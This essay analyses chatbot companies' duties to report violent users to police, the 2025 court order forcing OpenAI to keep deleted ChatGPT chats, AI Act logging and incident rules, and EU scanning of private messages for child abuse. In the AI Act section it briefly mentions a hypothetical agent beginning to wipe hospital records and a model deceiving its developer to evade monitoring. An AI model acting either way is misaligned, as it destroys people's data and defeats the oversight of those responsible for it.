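OpenAI has said that it did not alert the police because the case fell below its threshold for reporting. It defended a high threshold by saying that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns. In giving these reasons, it did not claim that the law forbade a report. The argument about privacy law comes mainly from outside the company. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure*, says that the emergency exception in Canada's federal privacy act, PIPEDA, suits clear-cut crises but is poorly suited to the uncertain signals a chatbot produces. He argues that the safest course for a foreign company that cannot tell whether the exception applies is to do nothing.

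The exception, section 7(3)(e) of PIPEDA, lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual". If the person the information is about is alive, the organisation must inform that person of the disclosure in writing without delay. A company that used this exception to report a suspected attacker would therefore have to tell the suspect, possibly before the police had acted.

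Section 7(3)(d) has had less attention and may suit a report to the police better. It allows an organisation to disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if the organisation has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, current or imminent offence. It does not require the organisation to inform the suspect. Both provisions permit disclosure but do not require it, so a company that stays silent does not breach either.

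European and American law have their own versions.

| Provision | What the company must be able to show | Whom it may tell | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(e) | An emergency threatens someone's life, health or security | Anyone who needs the information because of it | In writing, without delay |
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(d)(i) | Reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a past, current or approaching offence | A government institution | None required by this provision |
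| GDPR, vital interests | Disclosure is necessary to protect someone's life | Whoever needs it for that purpose | General transparency rules |
| GDPR, legitimate interests | Disclosure is necessary, and the user's rights do not outweigh the interest | In this setting, the police or another competent authority | General transparency rules |
| US Stored Communications Act, section 2702(b)(8) | A good-faith belief that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | An American public authority | None required by this provision |

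The GDPR's vital-interests basis covers other people's lives as well as the user's, but when someone else's life is at stake, the regulation's preamble reserves it for cases that plainly have no other basis. For sensitive data, Article 9 allows a vital-interests exception only if the person the data describe is physically or legally unable to consent. A user who has written about her depression and about shooting people can usually consent, though she is unlikely to. Legitimate interests look like the better basis for a report to police in Europe, since the preamble says that a controller has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security, but relying on them would not solve the problem with sensitive data.

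In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It covers crimes that are "likely to take place", which may include crimes further in the future than "about to be committed" would. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is debatable, because the service stores what users type but also generates the replies.

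The American provision is fairly generous to companies. It requires only good faith, and in 2002 Congress removed the requirement that the danger be "immediate", although the emergency must still call for disclosure without delay. But lawyers disagree about whether the statute covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it in 1986 for messages between people. It also limits the public authorities that may receive the text to American ones. If the statute applied, OpenAI might have had to send the messages to the RCMP through the FBI, or rely on another exception, such as the user's consent.

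### Whether an early warning is an emergency

The legality of a disclosure would depend on what OpenAI reasonably believed at the time. In June 2025 its reviewers could not tell whether or when an attack would come, so the eight months between the ban and the shooting don't by themselves show that the exceptions were unavailable.

All of these provisions except legitimate interests focus on imminent danger, whereas a warning of this sort usually concerns a small chance of violence spread over a long period. Suppose that users who write such messages have a 1 per cent chance of attacking someone within the next year. This figure is invented and probably very high. Spread evenly, it comes to about 1 in 36,500 on any given day. Few people would call that an emergency, yet a company that knew of 100 such users could expect one of them to attack somebody within the year. If it reported all 100,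 the police would on average visit 99 people who would not have attacked anyone in that time.

OpenAI's finding that there was no imminent risk also made it harder to use section 7(3)(e), which allows disclosure in an emergency. The employees who wanted to call the police presumably saw the danger differently, and on their view the exception could well have applied. Section 7(3)(d) would have required messages that pointed to an offence, such as a threat or the illegal possession of a weapon, and violent fiction would not have been enough.

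A company that is unsure whether to report a user can also first describe the case to a threat-assessment specialist or the police without identifying her, and disclose her name only if they judge the danger to be real. Saying that "a user in Canada" has written certain things reveals little personal data if the company removes the details that could identify her.

Fear of punishment is not a very convincing explanation for OpenAI's silence. In Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians' privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), Teresa Scassa, a professor of information law at the University of Ottawa, points out that the federal privacy commissioner can issue findings but cannot make orders or impose fines. A company that reported a user in good faith but was wrong risked bad publicity and possibly a lawsuit, but not a fine from the commissioner like those regulators can impose under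 the GDPR.

### For and against a duty to report

The case for a legal duty starts from the monitoring that companies already do. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who sits on the government's online safety advisory group, told Osman that this monitoring is unregulated and that the public does not know who does it or on what terms. On this view, a legal duty would mainly set rules for decisions that companies now make in private, rather than create surveillance.

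Bélisle-Pipon also questions OpenAI's competence to judge threats. Under the Tarasoff principle, named after a 1976 California judgment, a therapist may have to act to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The principle relies on a trained clinician to tell a violent fantasy from an intention. OpenAI applied a similar standard, but he says engineers and content moderators applied it. He wants binding thresholds for referral, drawn up with mental health professionals, police and privacy experts. He also wants an independent body to receive the worst cases, with specialists who could choose between a call from a social worker and a visit from armed officers. He thinks a ban alone may make matters worse, because it protects the company while leaving a person with violent thoughts cut off from anyone who might intervene.

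Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doubts that a low reporting threshold could be confined to chatbots. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their email, and that he sees no significant difference between email and chatbots. From what he had heard of OpenAI's process, he thought a high threshold sounded reasonable. In the same article, the sociologist Mike Zajko warned that police lack the expertise to judge much of what people tell chatbots, particularly when those people have mental health problems.

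Any law that penalises companies for failing to report is likely to cause over-reporting. If a company faces a large penalty for missing one attacker and none for reporting a harmless user, it will report whenever it is in doubt. This harms the users who are wrongly reported and makes it harder for the police to find the serious warnings. A law could correct this by requiring reasonable grounds for a report, protecting companies that apply that standard carefully and still get it wrong, and penalising careless reports too.

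The worry about people in distress is harder to test. Someone who has frightening thoughts may confide in a chatbot because it is private, and might stop if the conversation could lead to a police visit. This could affect many people. A security executive quoted by Global News said that more than one in seven North American teenagers take mental health advice from a chatbot every week. It isn't clear how many of them would stop, or whether those who did would turn to a person or to nobody. People may also fear a referral to a nurse less than a referral to the police, which is a reason to take Bélisle-Pipon's independent body seriously.

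The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, wants narrow safeguards based on warrants. Under its law enforcement policy (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI already asks American and other authorities for valid legal process, such as a subpoena or search warrant, when they seek user data from its US company. Warrants protect people well once the police have a suspect, but police can only ask for one if they know whom to investigate, and in June 2025 the people who had read the messages worked at OpenAI. Bill C-22, which the Canadian government introduced in March 2026 to widen police access to online data, has the same limit and does not oblige companies to report anyone.

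Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has taken a position between the two camps. In March he said that Canada must protect people from "imminent harms" and could do so in a way that protects privacy and "includes appropriate thresholds". He did not say what those thresholds should be. paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026) reports that in May, while presenting his findings on ChatGPT's training data, he called the duty to disclose risks to the authorities a separate and important question that might lead Parliament to amend the law.

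His word "imminent" matters because a threshold that requires imminence would be close to the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, and might have led to the same decision. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who also advises the government, told Osman that any threshold in law would have to be very narrow. Requiring companies to report on slight suspicion would expose intimate conversations, but they would miss the next attacker if the threshold were too high.

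### Bill C-34

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Act covering large social media and chatbot services, among others, and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. The bill would not require a chatbot company to report anyone to the police for planning violence.

Section 58 of the bill, in the first-reading text published by the Government of Canada, would require a chatbot company to give the commission a digital safety plan. The plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. If the company did notify the police, the plan would also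 have to state how many times, which forces and in what circumstances.

The company must also publish the plan, but the public version leaves out the circumstances of each notification and any other details about it that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Neither version may contain personal information. The public would normally learn how often a company went to the police, and the commission would also learn why. This partly addresses Geist's complaint, made in BetaKit, that it should not take a meeting between a minister and company executives to find out what the rules are.

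A count of notifications alone does not show whether a company is careful or reports users too readily. If a company reports 400 users, readers also need to know how many of them were dangerous. The bill does not expressly require companies to report outcomes, though regulations could add that requirement. Publishing the counts might also lead companies to report more users, since no company would want to have reported nobody in the year of an attack.

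The threshold in section 58 is lower than the one in PIPEDA. The bill's wording is grounds to *suspect* a *risk*, and it does not specify when the violence might happen, whereas section 7(3)(d)(i) of PIPEDA requires grounds to *believe* that the information relates to an offence that has happened, is happening or is about to happen. Section 58 calls for companies to describe their disclosures but does not authorise any. If a company used the bill's wording as its test for calling the police, PIPEDA might not clearly permit some of its reports. Parliament could close this gap by amending either text, or through Canada's separate privacy bill of 2026.

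Chatbots would have a more direct duty when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* reads this as a duty to refer the *conversation* to a crisis service, which might include the RCMP. Osler's reading, in which the company points the user to help and passes nothing on, seems more natural for a duty to "direct the user". If Osler is right, the measure would intrude little on privacy, but it would also do little about a user who ignores the advice.

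Companies that broke the act could face administrative penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for offences such as defying the commission's orders. The bill does not require companies to search for harmful content. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill may engage.

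As of 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments succeed. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, and the clauses on notifying the police could pass with little scrutiny.

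### The Florida arrest

In October 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported her. She had allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office, according to the local broadcaster WINK News, cited in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious crime in Florida.

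Anthropic's procedure closely resembles OpenAI's in June 2025, in which software flagged the messages and people then reviewed them against a threshold of credibility. Anthropic's case was easier to judge because the woman had allegedly named a target and stated a plan, while press reports described Van Rootselaar's messages as scenarios involving gun violence. Anthropic also did not have to consider whether to send the text abroad, because it was an American company reporting to an American police force.

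The case shows that a chatbot company can report a user before any violence occurs, but not that the report prevented an attack, because nobody knows whether the user would have carried out the plan. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a "diary" and apparently did not know that employees could read it. Supporters of reporting can cite her alleged threat against the sheriff's office, while critics can object that she may lose her liberty over words she thought nobody would see.

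### A threshold OpenAI set for itself

The main obstacle to reporting the account to the police in June 2025 was OpenAI's own decision. The company already had a procedure for such reports, and some employees wanted to use it, but its leadership decided that the case did not meet the standard the company had written. By the end of February 2026, with PIPEDA unchanged, OpenAI had loosened that standard and said that the same account would now qualify.

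Legal uncertainty was at most a secondary factor, but it could matter more as companies report weaker warning signs. PIPEDA sets no threshold for how likely or imminent an attack must be before a company may disclose a user's messages. Dufresne could reduce this uncertainty by issuing guidance on sections 7(3)(d) and 7(3)(e), without waiting for Parliament. Guidance would make it legally safer for a company to call the police, though the company could still decide not to.

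## Deleted conversations and the investigation of incidents: the 2025 OpenAI preservation order

The argument over Tumbler Ridge concerned conversations that OpenAI still had. After other incidents, the conversation may be gone because the user deleted it or the company's retention period ran out. For four and a half months in 2025, a court in a New York copyright case required OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, in case they contained evidence of copying from newspapers.

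### The order of 13 May 2025

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for people who have not paid for them. The stored prompts and answers, which the court calls output logs, could show how often ChatGPT does this.

OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations but was still deleting those that users had erased or had started as temporary chats. In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the gathering of evidence, to stop the deletions. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted and, if it could not, whether a legal rule prevented it or the company preferred not to. OpenAI's lawyers cited users' wishes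 and "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world.

By May, Wang still had no clear answer, and the publishers had told her that the volume of deleted chats was significant. Her *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", from then on until further notice. It applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order does not name any such law or discuss whether OpenAI would break one by complying.

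Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May denied OpenAI's request to reconsider. She worried that deletions would bias the evidence. A user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying might hear about the lawsuit and delete all their conversations. If many users did this, the surviving conversations would understate the copying, even if there were billions of them. She invited proposals for testing whether the deleted chats differed from the rest. On 27 May she endorsed a sampling exercise that OpenAI had suggested for this purpose, but left the preservation order in force in the meantime.

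According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses using the API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no text to preserve.

### OpenAI's objections

On 3 June OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to set the order aside. It argued that nobody had produced evidence of users deleting chats to hide copying, and that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 per cent of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. It said full compliance would take months of engineering work and break its promises to people who had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and business plans. OpenAI added that the suspicion that users were hiding copying made even less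 sense for the API, because API customers cannot choose individual requests to delete.

The objection relied on these promises and on American rules about proportionate evidence-gathering. It did not cite the GDPR, and neither of Wang's May orders discusses that law. On its public page, OpenAI answered the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying that the company had to follow the law and that the publishers' demand did not fit its privacy standards.

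Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. EFF, an American digital rights group, called this kind of assumption unsupported. It pointed out that hackers can steal retained data and police can demand them, and it wanted courts to limit such orders to relevant and useful information.

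### What OpenAI still holds

The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the general preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, set the end date as 26 September 2025, 136 days after the duty began. OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to almost 90 website domains listed by the publishers, many of them small news sites. This narrower duty applies wherever the users are, so it can cover Europeans' chats.

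OpenAI says the remaining stored data covers April to September 2025, presumably because chats that users deleted in mid-April had not yet been removed when the order arrived. A small, audited legal and security team can access the data only to meet legal obligations.

In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe the agreement as a move from a blanket duty to preserve data to a targeted one. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. A company that can pause deletion for a single account has less reason to fear an order covering every account. OpenAI seems to have found such targeted pauses hard in May 2025.

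### The separate dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first asked for 120 million, then accepted 20 million as a start. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and left out business and API customers.

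OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) described the 20 million conversations as "private" and cited a well-known law article by Paul Ohm on how often anonymisation fails. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample anyway. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties may use the evidence. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

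By the publishers' account, OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and on 22 January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. In March she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), and put off deciding whether to punish it.

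In July 2026, the publishers filed a new motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

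### Everyone's chats, or only the relevant ones?

The right to erasure does not apply to the extent that a company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR does not restrict this exemption to European courts or to the company's own claims, so a lawsuit in New York can qualify. Deciding how much data the claim needs is harder. A conversation in which ChatGPT recited a Times article is plainly evidence. If OpenAI's figure is right, though, almost all the deleted chats were unrelated to the claim, as a stranger's conversation about her divorce would be.

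The publishers' best answer is that nobody can pick out the relevant chats without first keeping all of them. This is a good reason for a short general freeze. It is a weaker reason for an indefinite one, because much of what the publishers wanted to know was statistical: how often does ChatGPT reproduce articles, and does it happen more in deleted chats? A random sample can answer that. At a rate of 0.006 per cent, 20 million conversations would contain

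$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00006 = 1{,}200$$

relevant ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6 per cent either way. OpenAI could have set aside a sample of that size from the deleted chats and let the rest go.

The EDPB's predecessor took a similar line in a 2009 paper on pre-trial discovery in the United States. It accepted that companies may keep data relevant to a specific or imminent lawsuit until the case is over, but not that they may keep personal data at random in case someone sues one day. The paper predates the GDPR and does not bind courts, but the GDPR's wording gives regulators little reason to be more permissive now.

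The exception therefore covers relevant chats for as long as the case lasts, and arguably everyone's chats for the weeks it takes to agree on a sample or a filter. Sensitive data are less of a problem here than in an archive kept for misuse monitoring, because Article 9 has its own exception for legal claims, though that exception also applies only where the processing is necessary.

### An American order under European law

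The GDPR's "legal obligation" basis for processing personal data and the matching exception to erasure cover only obligations under EU or member-state law, so a company cannot rely on either when the order comes from a court in New York.

If a foreign court or authority orders a company to transfer or disclose personal data, Article 48 of the GDPR allows the order to be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, one of which covers legal claims.

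Article 48 is a poor fit for the preservation order because Wang told OpenAI to keep data, not to disclose them. It is also hard to apply to American defendants that may already hold the data in the United States. It would have mattered more for the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to disclose, if any of them came from Europeans who were still identifiable.

OpenAI's most plausible lawful basis for keeping Europeans' deleted chats was legitimate interests, since any company has an interest in obeying a court that can punish it. But the company must still show that it needs the data, which depends on whether the chats are relevant to the lawsuit.

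Foreign privacy law does not automatically excuse a company from obeying an American court order. In 1987, in a case about two French aircraft makers, the Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, although judges should weigh the other country's interests. OpenAI could in principle have faced sanctions in New York for deleting a chat and a complaint in Europe for keeping it.

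The October agreement avoided this conflict but left open whether OpenAI had acted lawfully in storing Europeans' deleted chats until then. It ended the hold on most European data and continued it for the listed domains, which came close to the distinction in Article 17(3)(e) between data relevant to legal claims and everyone's data.

### When one conversation matters

An investigator looking into a death or an attack has a harder problem than the publishers had, because the investigator needs to know what happened to one person. The publishers could work from a sample because they wanted to know how often something happened. If a company kept a random 1 per cent of deleted chats, it would have a 1 per cent chance of holding any particular one. Until the harm comes to light, the relevant chat may also look like millions of others.

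In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, on 11 April. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. In their complaint they quoted months of messages and said that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of them for self-harm. OpenAI replied that his full history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. Each side relied on different parts of the record.

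If he had deleted the chats on the day he died, OpenAI would have erased them by 11 May under its normal schedule, two days before Wang's order and 107 days before his parents sued. A company that kept all text for six months would still have had the chats from late February onward when they sued in late August, but it would have lost the earlier ones, and he had started using ChatGPT the previous September.

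Teenagers may delete conversations to keep their parents from reading them, and most who do so come to no harm. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, but their chats also describe living friends and relatives.

To show how often a type of incident occurs, companies could publish the number of incidents and the number of relevant conversations without revealing what anyone wrote. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users who ask for support. They found two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in a public incident database. The 12 reports represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some described whole groups of users. A range that wide is of little use to a regulator. To tell whether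 chatbots are becoming more harmful or only more widely used, an analyst also needs to know how many conversations involve users seeking such support. The paper notes that such usage data are rarely public.

### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some records before anyone knows whether they will matter.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
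| Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic recording of events | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery |
| Article 19 | The same providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
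| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice, when the rules defining high-risk systems apply |
| Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |

A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Articles 12 and 19 would not have required OpenAI to keep Adam Raine's conversations. Article 55 covers the models behind such chatbots but sets no retention period for users' chats. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies should keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but this helps only after someone has identified the incident.

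The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems fits storage limitation fairly well, because the company has an obligation under EU law and a legislature has judged the period necessary. But Articles 19 and 26(6) apply unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, so a company cannot treat the AI Act as overriding the GDPR. The most natural reading is that keeping event logs for six months is lawful, and that a company wanting to keep them longer or record more must justify this under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

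Article 12 also requires a record of events, not transcripts. A recruitment system could record that at 10.42 a certain version of the software ranked applicant 317 below the cut-off, without storing another copy of her CV. That protects her privacy, but it may not be enough to find out why she ranked so low.

The reporting deadlines run from the moment the provider learns of the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives them as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The provider must also investigate, which gives it a solid reason to keep the relevant logs until the inquiry ends. But it cannot recover logs that expired before anyone noticed the harm.

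The AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses because it requires harm to have occurred. If an AI agent starts to wipe a hospital's records and a technician stops it in time, the provider need not report it and has to find another justification for keeping the logs, probably legitimate interests. California's 2025 law on frontier models is broader in one respect. Its definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody has yet been harmed, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

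### What the incident papers want companies to record

Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies record inputs, outputs, the model version, its settings and other technical details, in storage that reveals tampering and logs every access. They also want companies to keep as little identifiable data as possible, pseudonymise it where feasible, and document where it goes and how long they keep it. They acknowledge that these aims conflict, because the fewer details a company keeps, the harder it becomes to reconstruct an incident. They propose no retention periods and leave each company to decide how to balance the two aims.

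The paper's principles and detailed guidelines do not quite match on lawful bases. The principles call for users' informed consent or rigorous anonymisation, in which they include pseudonymisation, while the guidelines accept any lawful basis, including legitimate interests. The guidelines are closer to the GDPR, under which pseudonymised logs are still personal data. Sidhu and colleagues themselves cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

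### Targeted holds, sealed storage and tiered retention

A targeted hold stops deletion for particular accounts, as the October agreement did for the listed domains. Because it doesn't affect other users, it is by far the easiest remedy to defend under the GDPR. If a family or the police report a death, a company could preserve the data in that person's account the same day. But a hold can only preserve data that has not yet been deleted, so its value depends on how long the company keeps text by default.

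Sealed storage, like OpenAI's segregated store of deleted chats, solves that problem by keeping more data but letting fewer people see it. This reduces the risk that curious employees will read the chats or that the company will quietly reuse them for training. It does less to address EFF's other concerns, because a hacker may break into the store and a court can order the company to open it. Sealing the data also restricts the company's own safety staff. OpenAI says it may use the 2025 store only to meet legal obligations, so its researchers cannot search those months of deleted chats for warning signs they missed.

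With tiered retention, a company deletes most text quickly and keeps flagged conversations for longer, as Anthropic already does. This protects most users' privacy but depends on software to recognise which conversations will matter. In a study of faults in generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The figure may not apply to suicides or attacks, but a company that keeps only what its software flags will still lose some of the records an investigator needs. In the Raine case, the software did flag messages, and a rule that preserved the whole conversation around each flag would have saved much of the record even if the user had deleted it.

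The three could be combined. A company might keep deleted chats in sealed storage for six months, open them only for a named account after a death, a serious injury or a court order, and then hold that account's chats until the inquiry ended. It could keep flagged conversations longer. This would increase the privacy risk for everyone else. Keeping deleted text for six months instead of 30 days means holding about six times as much of it at any time. All of it would be exposed if the safeguards failed, and nearly all of it would belong to people who had asked the company to delete it.

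It is hard to say whether that is worth it for a general chatbot, because companies do not publish how often investigators arrive after the relevant conversations have been deleted. The case is much stronger for a targeted hold that starts as soon as someone reports a serious harm, because it does not affect other users.

### Legal uncertainty in Europe, a company's choice elsewhere

The main obstacle to keeping deleted chats for incident investigations in Europe is legal uncertainty. Nobody with authority has said how far the legal-claims exception extends beyond relevant data, or whether a possible future incident can justify keeping a chat that the user has deleted. Article 48 comes closest to an express prohibition, but it covers disclosure in response to a foreign order, not storage. OpenAI chose the 30-day deletion schedule, since neither the GDPR nor any general American law sets that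 period. The EDPB could remove much of the uncertainty by stating when a company may pause deletion after a reported harm, for which accounts and for how long.

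## Scanning private messages for child abuse material: the EU exemption that lapsed in 2026

The GDPR leaves room for argument about how long a chatbot company may keep a conversation, but the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 leaves much less when the conversation is between two people. The directive protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 companies have needed an exemption from it to scan private messages for images of child abuse. The exemption lapsed after 3 April 2026 and returned on 31 July. Several of the largest companies kept scanning without it in the meantime.

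### Why scanning needed an exemption

Article 5(1) of the directive bars anyone but the users from listening to, storing or otherwise monitoring communications without the users' consent, unless a law permits it. Article 6(1) restricts the use of traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when. For years these rules applied to telephone companies but not to webmail or messaging apps, which had to comply only with the GDPR. On 21 December 2020 a new EU telecoms code widened the definition of a communications service to include webmail and messaging apps, which brought them under the directive.

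When the exemption lapsed, companies could no longer rely on the GDPR alone to search messages for child abuse, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the law that restored the exemption. Member states may pass their own exceptions under Article 15(1) of the directive, but not all have.

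The EU adopted the first exemption in July 2021. It suspended Articles 5(1) and 6(1) for companies that chose to look for child abuse material or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. The 2026 version keeps most of its conditions. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, assess its effect on privacy, consult the data protection regulator and, within 12 months, delete what they find. A human must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it.

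The exemption lifts only the ePrivacy rules, so a company still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR.

### Known images and new ones

Hash matching finds copies of known abuse images. Software computes a short code, the hash, from each picture and compares it with a database of hashes from verified images. A cryptographic hash finds exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds cropped, resized or filtered copies. The comparison reveals nothing about pictures that do not match. Companies need classifiers, like those that flag chatbot conversations, to find new images or grooming.

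Hash matching is far more accurate than classifiers. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), its second evaluation of the exemption, cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash-matching tool, is wrong at most once in 50 billion times. It also cites Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, whose classifier can reach 99 per cent precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 flags are correct. The evaluation equates this with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but a false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that the tool flags, which is a different measure.

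The difference matters because abuse material, like harmful chatbot conversations, is rare. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. A classifier that flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless items would produce about 9.6 million wrong flags. Even if it also found all 26,000 abuse images, the share of correct flags would be

$$\frac{26{,}000}{26{,}000 + 9{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.3\%$$

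To reach 99 per cent precision on this traffic, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 37 million. PhotoDNA, at its estimated rate of wrong flags, would probably make none. Microsoft must have missed some abuse images, but its traffic would have to contain several hundred times as many as it found for even half of the classifier's flags to be right.

The error figures that companies gave the Commission are hard to compare, because each company counted something different.

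| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What it counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items it restored after users appealed |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags for grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | Too little data to calculate a rate |

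Meta's rate is a minimum because it leaves out users who were wrongly accused and did not appeal. Only Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reports separate figures for the harder task of finding new images and grooming. Its rate of 13 per cent means that roughly one flag in eight leads a moderator to read a conversation that needs no action.

These rates are also a poor guide to whether an image is illegal where the user lives, so police may be unable to act on a correct match. Companies send their findings to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that forwards them to police forces around the world. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that only slightly more than half of the reports that reach Germany's federal police, the BKA, are relevant to criminal law. Sweden likewise told the Commission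 that not all reports describe crimes under Swedish law.

### Expiry and return

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption a second time, until April 2028. On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter and much narrower version. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, companies could have searched only for material that someone had already identified or flagged, and only among users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection with it. The exemption would not have covered traffic data or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

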